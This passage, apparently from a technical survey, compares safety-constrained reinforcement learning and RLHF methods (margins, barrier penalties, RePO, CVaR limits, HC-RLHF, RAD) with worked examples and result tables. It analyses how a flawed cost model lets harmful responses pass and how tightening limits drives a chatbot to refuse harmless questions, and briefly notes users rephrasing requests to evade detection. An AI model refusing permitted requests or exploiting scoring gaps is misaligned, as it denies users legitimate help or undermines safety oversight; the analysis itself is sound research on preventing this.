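In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) set the margin in advance, in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ training samples. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best reward takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, the same rate as without a margin. The previous method with zero violation needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$, so halving the error multiplied the number of samples by 32 instead of 4.

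The margin reduces reward only slightly because some policy is well below the limit. Suppose a strictly safe policy is $\varphi$ below the limit. Using it in a fraction $m/\varphi$ of runs, and the best policy in the rest, creates a margin of $m$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $m/\varphi$. In the earlier robot example, the careful policy has $\varphi=5$, and its reward is 2 lower than that of the best mixture of the careful and reckless policies. A margin of 1 therefore reduces reward by $\tfrac15\times2=0.4$, which matches the multiplier.

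This guarantee makes the strong assumptions that the developer knows $\varphi$ and has a simulator that can start from any state and action. Violation is zero only in expectation over training runs, so a single run can still end over the limit. The theorem doesn't specify a constant in the margin, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.02 when they tested the method on a simulated queue with limits on service and arrivals. With the margin, the constraint values averaged over 200 runs stayed on the safe side, and the reward was similar to the reward without it.

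*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) extends the idea to policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks. The number of samples required grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, down from $1/\epsilon^6$ for an earlier method without a margin. An extra loss of reward remains if the network cannot represent the best policy. The constraint holds for the average over all the policies from training, so a policy that swings back and forth across the limit could satisfy the theorem.

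All three papers assume that the costs the algorithm observes are correct apart from random noise. Their margins cover the noise from limited data, but their theory doesn't address systematic errors in the cost model.

### Penalties that begin inside the limit

A developer can also make the penalty start before the policy reaches the limit. Kim and colleagues' logarithmic barrier does this for walking robots, but it becomes infinite at the limit, so a policy that starts outside needs special treatment. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, use a barrier that the policy can cross. For an excess cost $x=J_C-d$ and a weight $\chi$, the penalty has the form

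$$\frac{\chi}{\kappa}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa x}\big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply it turns on. Its slope, the effective price of cost, is $\chi\,\sigma(\kappa x)$. This is near zero deep inside the limit, $\chi/2$ at the limit and nearly $\chi$ well beyond it.

With a fixed weight, the barrier creates a margin only if $\chi$ is more than twice the reward gained per extra unit of cost at the limit. For the robot, that gain is 0.4, so $\chi$ must exceed 0.8. With a limit of 25 and $\kappa=1$, the policy settles at a cost of 23.6 when $\chi=2$, but at 25.7 when $\chi=0.6$.

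Dey and colleagues adjust the weight $\chi$ during training using the basic multiplier update. The weight stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, so the barrier leaves no lasting margin. But it damps the oscillation, much as APPO's quadratic term does, because the effective penalty weight responds to the current cost.

The experiments fit this reading. At a limit of 25, the final average cost was 25 on both Circle tasks. On seven of eight tasks, the method had the highest reward of those within the limit, and on the eighth its cost was 27. The limit did not matter on one of the seven, a humanoid running task, because every method had a cost of zero. With $\kappa=1$, which gives little damping, the cost oscillated and the reward was lower. With $\kappa=100$, the barrier was almost a hard edge, and the cost fluctuated close to the limit. $\kappa=10$ worked best, and $\kappa=15$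 did about as well.

Dey and colleagues also prove that, with $n$ constraints, the best penalized score is at most $n\log2/\kappa$ worse than the best score within the limits. The bound is one-sided, so it does not cap the violation.

### Why a margin cannot fix a false acceptance

Response C is as harmful as B but has the same cost score as the harmless A. When C was added, with a KL penalty of strength 0.5 and a limit of 0, the policy gave B 50% of the time and C 31%.

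Tightening the limit to −0.5 cuts B to 25%, as in the two-response example, but raises C to 47%, so total harm falls only from 81% to 72%. The measured average cost drops by 0.5, while the true average drops by about 0.19, from 0.62 to 0.43.

A and C have equal cost scores, so the multiplier cannot change the ratio between them, and about 62% of any share B loses always goes to C. Even a limit strict enough to eliminate B would leave about 62% of responses harmful, so no margin can bring the true average cost down to 0.

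### A limit on every response

A margin also leaves in place what Peng and colleagues call safety compensation, where very safe responses pay for harmful ones. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), removes the credit for being safer than necessary. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,c(x,y)\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In each batch, responses that score as safe train the policy only to be more helpful. For the others, training weighs reward against cost. The cost weight $\lambda$ grows with the average excess until it reaches a cap, and it never falls, so it can't cycle as the multiplier usually does. CS-RLHF also penalizes only the excess, but it averages the costs first, so safe responses still offset harmful ones.

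The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The change in reward is relative to the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
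| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama comparison is better controlled because Peng and colleagues trained both versions, whereas for Alpaca they used a published Safe RLHF model. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence than the cost model's, since the cost model in the table was also used to train RePO. The two columns use mostly different prompts, so the gap between 91.5% and 68.6% does not measure how often the cost model accepts harmful responses.

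RePO did not eliminate unsafe responses, even as measured by its own cost model. With a KL penalty and a capped weight, the optimal policy still assigns some small probability to every response the reference model can produce.

Random errors in the cost model also matter more under this rule, because RePO counts only positive scores, so positive and negative errors don't cancel as they would in an average. If a response has a true cost of 0 and the score's error has a standard deviation of 2, the average penalty is 0.8 instead of 0. Training therefore discourages borderline but acceptable responses.

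### A limit on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The robot that gets wedged in one run out of ten has an average cost of 20, but the worst tenth of its runs average 200. It therefore meets a limit of 25 on average cost but violates the same limit on CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) applies such a limit to robots. As *GIN* (2022) describes it, the method learns the mean $Q_C$ and variance $V_C$ of the future cost and treats the distribution as normal. The standard formula for CVaR is then

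$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=Q_C+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C}\ \le\ d,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

The costs of rare accidents are far from normally distributed. The wedged robot's cost has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 60, so the formula gives 125 for the worst tenth instead of 200. For the worst half, its estimate is too high, at 68 instead of 40.

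Enforcing the limit also depends on how accurately the critic estimates risk. WCSAC uses that estimate to update its multiplier, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates tail risk early in training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that WCSAC can fail to reach a policy within its risk limit in complex environments, and suggests that WCSAC's approximation of risk is the cause.

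A stricter setting does not always help. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) ran WCSAC in Safety Gym at $\alpha=0.9$ because that setting had given the best reward and the best cost. It limits the average cost over the worst 90% of runs, which is close to an ordinary limit on the average cost of all runs. One plausible reason stricter settings did worse is that the critic has little data on the worst few per cent of runs.

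### A test on held-out data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but require statistical confidence that the policy meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into two sets. On the first set, it trains a policy under the limit

$$\hat\mu_c+K\,\hat\sigma_c\le d,$$

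where $\hat\mu_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs. The term $K\hat\sigma_c$ is a margin that grows when costs are more varied and shrinks when there are more samples. The formula for $K$ contains deliberate inflation, by factors of 4 and 2, because training checks many policies against the same data and may find one that passes by luck.

The finished policy then answers the held-out prompts. From $n$ costs, the algorithm computes an upper bound on the true average,

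$$\hat\mu_c+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_c}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a policy that is over the limit is then at most $\delta$.

This test accounts for sampling noise. It also catches a last iterate that has swung over the limit, or one trained with a bad critic, because it evaluates the policy that the developer would deploy.

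In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$ and a limit of 0, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised maximum of 10%. Every candidate policy also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

A second experiment tested progressively stricter limits on Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 held-out samples. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, with one run per limit.

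GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. It rated the same method's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else, such as differences in how well each run optimized its objective.

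The t-test assumes the sample mean is roughly normal, which is reasonable for thousands of text responses but not for a few runs with rare accidents. Suppose a robot gets wedged in 13% of runs, for an average cost of 26 under a limit of 25. With 20 test runs and $\delta=0.1$, it passes whenever it gets wedged at most once, which happens 25% of the time. A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, such as Hoeffding's inequality, avoids this error but needs much more data. If no run can cost more than 200, a robot with a measured average of 20 needs about 1,800 test runs to pass.

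Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer trains ten policies that all exceed the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing its own test, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

### A limit on the whole distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu and colleagues propose in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the new policy's costs with those of the reference model across the whole distribution. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the policy's responses do not exceed. The new policy's cost distribution is better throughout if $Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. RAD's constraint is

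$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ decide which part of the distribution counts. Equal weights treat all responses alike, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version of CVaR.

The constraint measures improvement but does not subtract deterioration. Suppose every reference response has a safety cost of 0, while the new policy's responses have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and +50 in the other 10%. With equal weights the integral is 18, so the policy passes at $\Delta=10$ even though its worst responses are much worse than the reference responses. With all the weight on the worst 10%, the integral is 0 and the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance, and they report that the deterioration it ignores usually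 approaches zero as training converges.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and $\Delta=10$, and compared each version with Safe RLHF at an equivalent limit of −10. The first column gives the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe. For the other columns, GPT-4o-mini compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training.

| Weighting | Safe by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
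|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost, gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. Constraining the whole cost distribution with equal weights did no better. The gains came from weightings that emphasize high costs, and the power and exponential versions showed the clearest gains on HarmBench. Most of these rates varied by 2 to 10 percentage points across three training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

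The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but more safe responses, as expected from a limit on the tail. It won fewer comparisons on learned reward. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

### Noise, averaging and wrong scores

The next table applies several of these limits to both chatbot examples. The high-confidence limit assumes 400 test responses and 95% confidence.

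| Limit on estimated cost | Two responses: harmful | Two responses: reward | Three responses: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 81% |
| High-confidence bound at most 0 | 46% | 1.92 | 80% |
| Average at most −0.5 | 25% | 1.50 | 72% |
| Worst quarter averages at most 0 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 67% |
| Every response at most 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 62% |

Margins and high-confidence bounds protect against noise, but they reduce harm only as a side effect of lowering the average. RePO, CVaR and the tail-weighted versions of RAD keep safe cases from offsetting harmful ones, though they don't protect against noise on their own. CVaR also needs more data than an average because it is estimated from only the worst cases.

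None of the limits in the table protects against a wrong cost model. A and C have the same score, so every limit treats them the same, and the harmful share never falls below 62%. RAD does not separate A from C either. Pessimistic ensembles can help, but only if some of their models score C correctly.

Another problem is that HC-RLHF and RAD train the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF its zero point. A score of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, even though HC-RLHF can show with high confidence that the average score is below 0.

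### The price of a stricter limit

In the two-response example, ruling out every harmful response halves the reward. That loss is worthwhile if the reward came from answering dangerous requests, but a stricter limit can also lower the reward on harmless requests.

Suppose the cost model wrongly flags the answer to a harmless question, giving it a cost of +1, and gives a refusal a cost of −1. Refusing then lowers the measured cost by 2. If refusing also loses 1 unit of reward, it loses 0.5 units of reward per unit of cost removed. Replacing the harmful B with A lowers the measured cost by the same amount but loses 2 units of reward, or 1 per unit of cost removed. As the limit tightens, training first makes the change that loses less reward per unit of cost removed, so the chatbot refuses the harmless question before it stops giving B.

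Robots can lose most of their task performance in the same way. In Dey and colleagues' tests on the Car Button task, only two of nine methods met the safety cost limit of 25, and both ended with negative reward. PCPO, which is meant to project each updated policy back within the limit, earned a reward of 21 but had a safety cost of 275.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. A margin of 10 tightens a limit of 25 to 15, but the robot's careful policy has a cost of 20, so no mixture of its two policies meets the tightened limit. A multiplier would keep rising and leave the robot with only the careful policy.

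HC-RLHF reports such a failure by returning "No Solution Found". The guarantee counts this outcome as safe, but the developer then has to decide what to deploy. Chittepu and colleagues mention going back to the starting model as one option, but this could be worse than using the rejected policy, because the starting model has had no safety training and may be much further over the limit.

### What fresh human labels add

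A held-out test uses new prompts and responses but the same cost model, so more test data would make the average estimated cost more precise without correcting the cost model's errors. In the three-response example with a limit of −0.5, a test on 4,000 responses would put the average estimated cost within about 0.03 of −0.5. The policy would easily pass a test against the original limit of 0, even though 72% of its responses were harmful.

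In this example, about 62% of the responses that the cost model accepts are harmful, so people who labelled 20 of them would find about 12 harmful ones and notice the problem quickly. If C's score were corrected, a limit of 0 would hold the total share of harmful responses to 50%, and a limit of −0.5 would hold it to 25%, as the developer intended.

Real false acceptances are usually much rarer, so finding them takes more labels. If people find no harmful response in a random sample of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The high-confidence test also works directly on human labels. If people judge 20 of 1,000 responses harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is about 2.7%. The cost model's errors do not affect this bound because it is based on human judgments of harm.

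The labelled responses must come from the final policy. Even then, labelling does not remove errors that annotators share or any difference between the test prompts and real ones. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.
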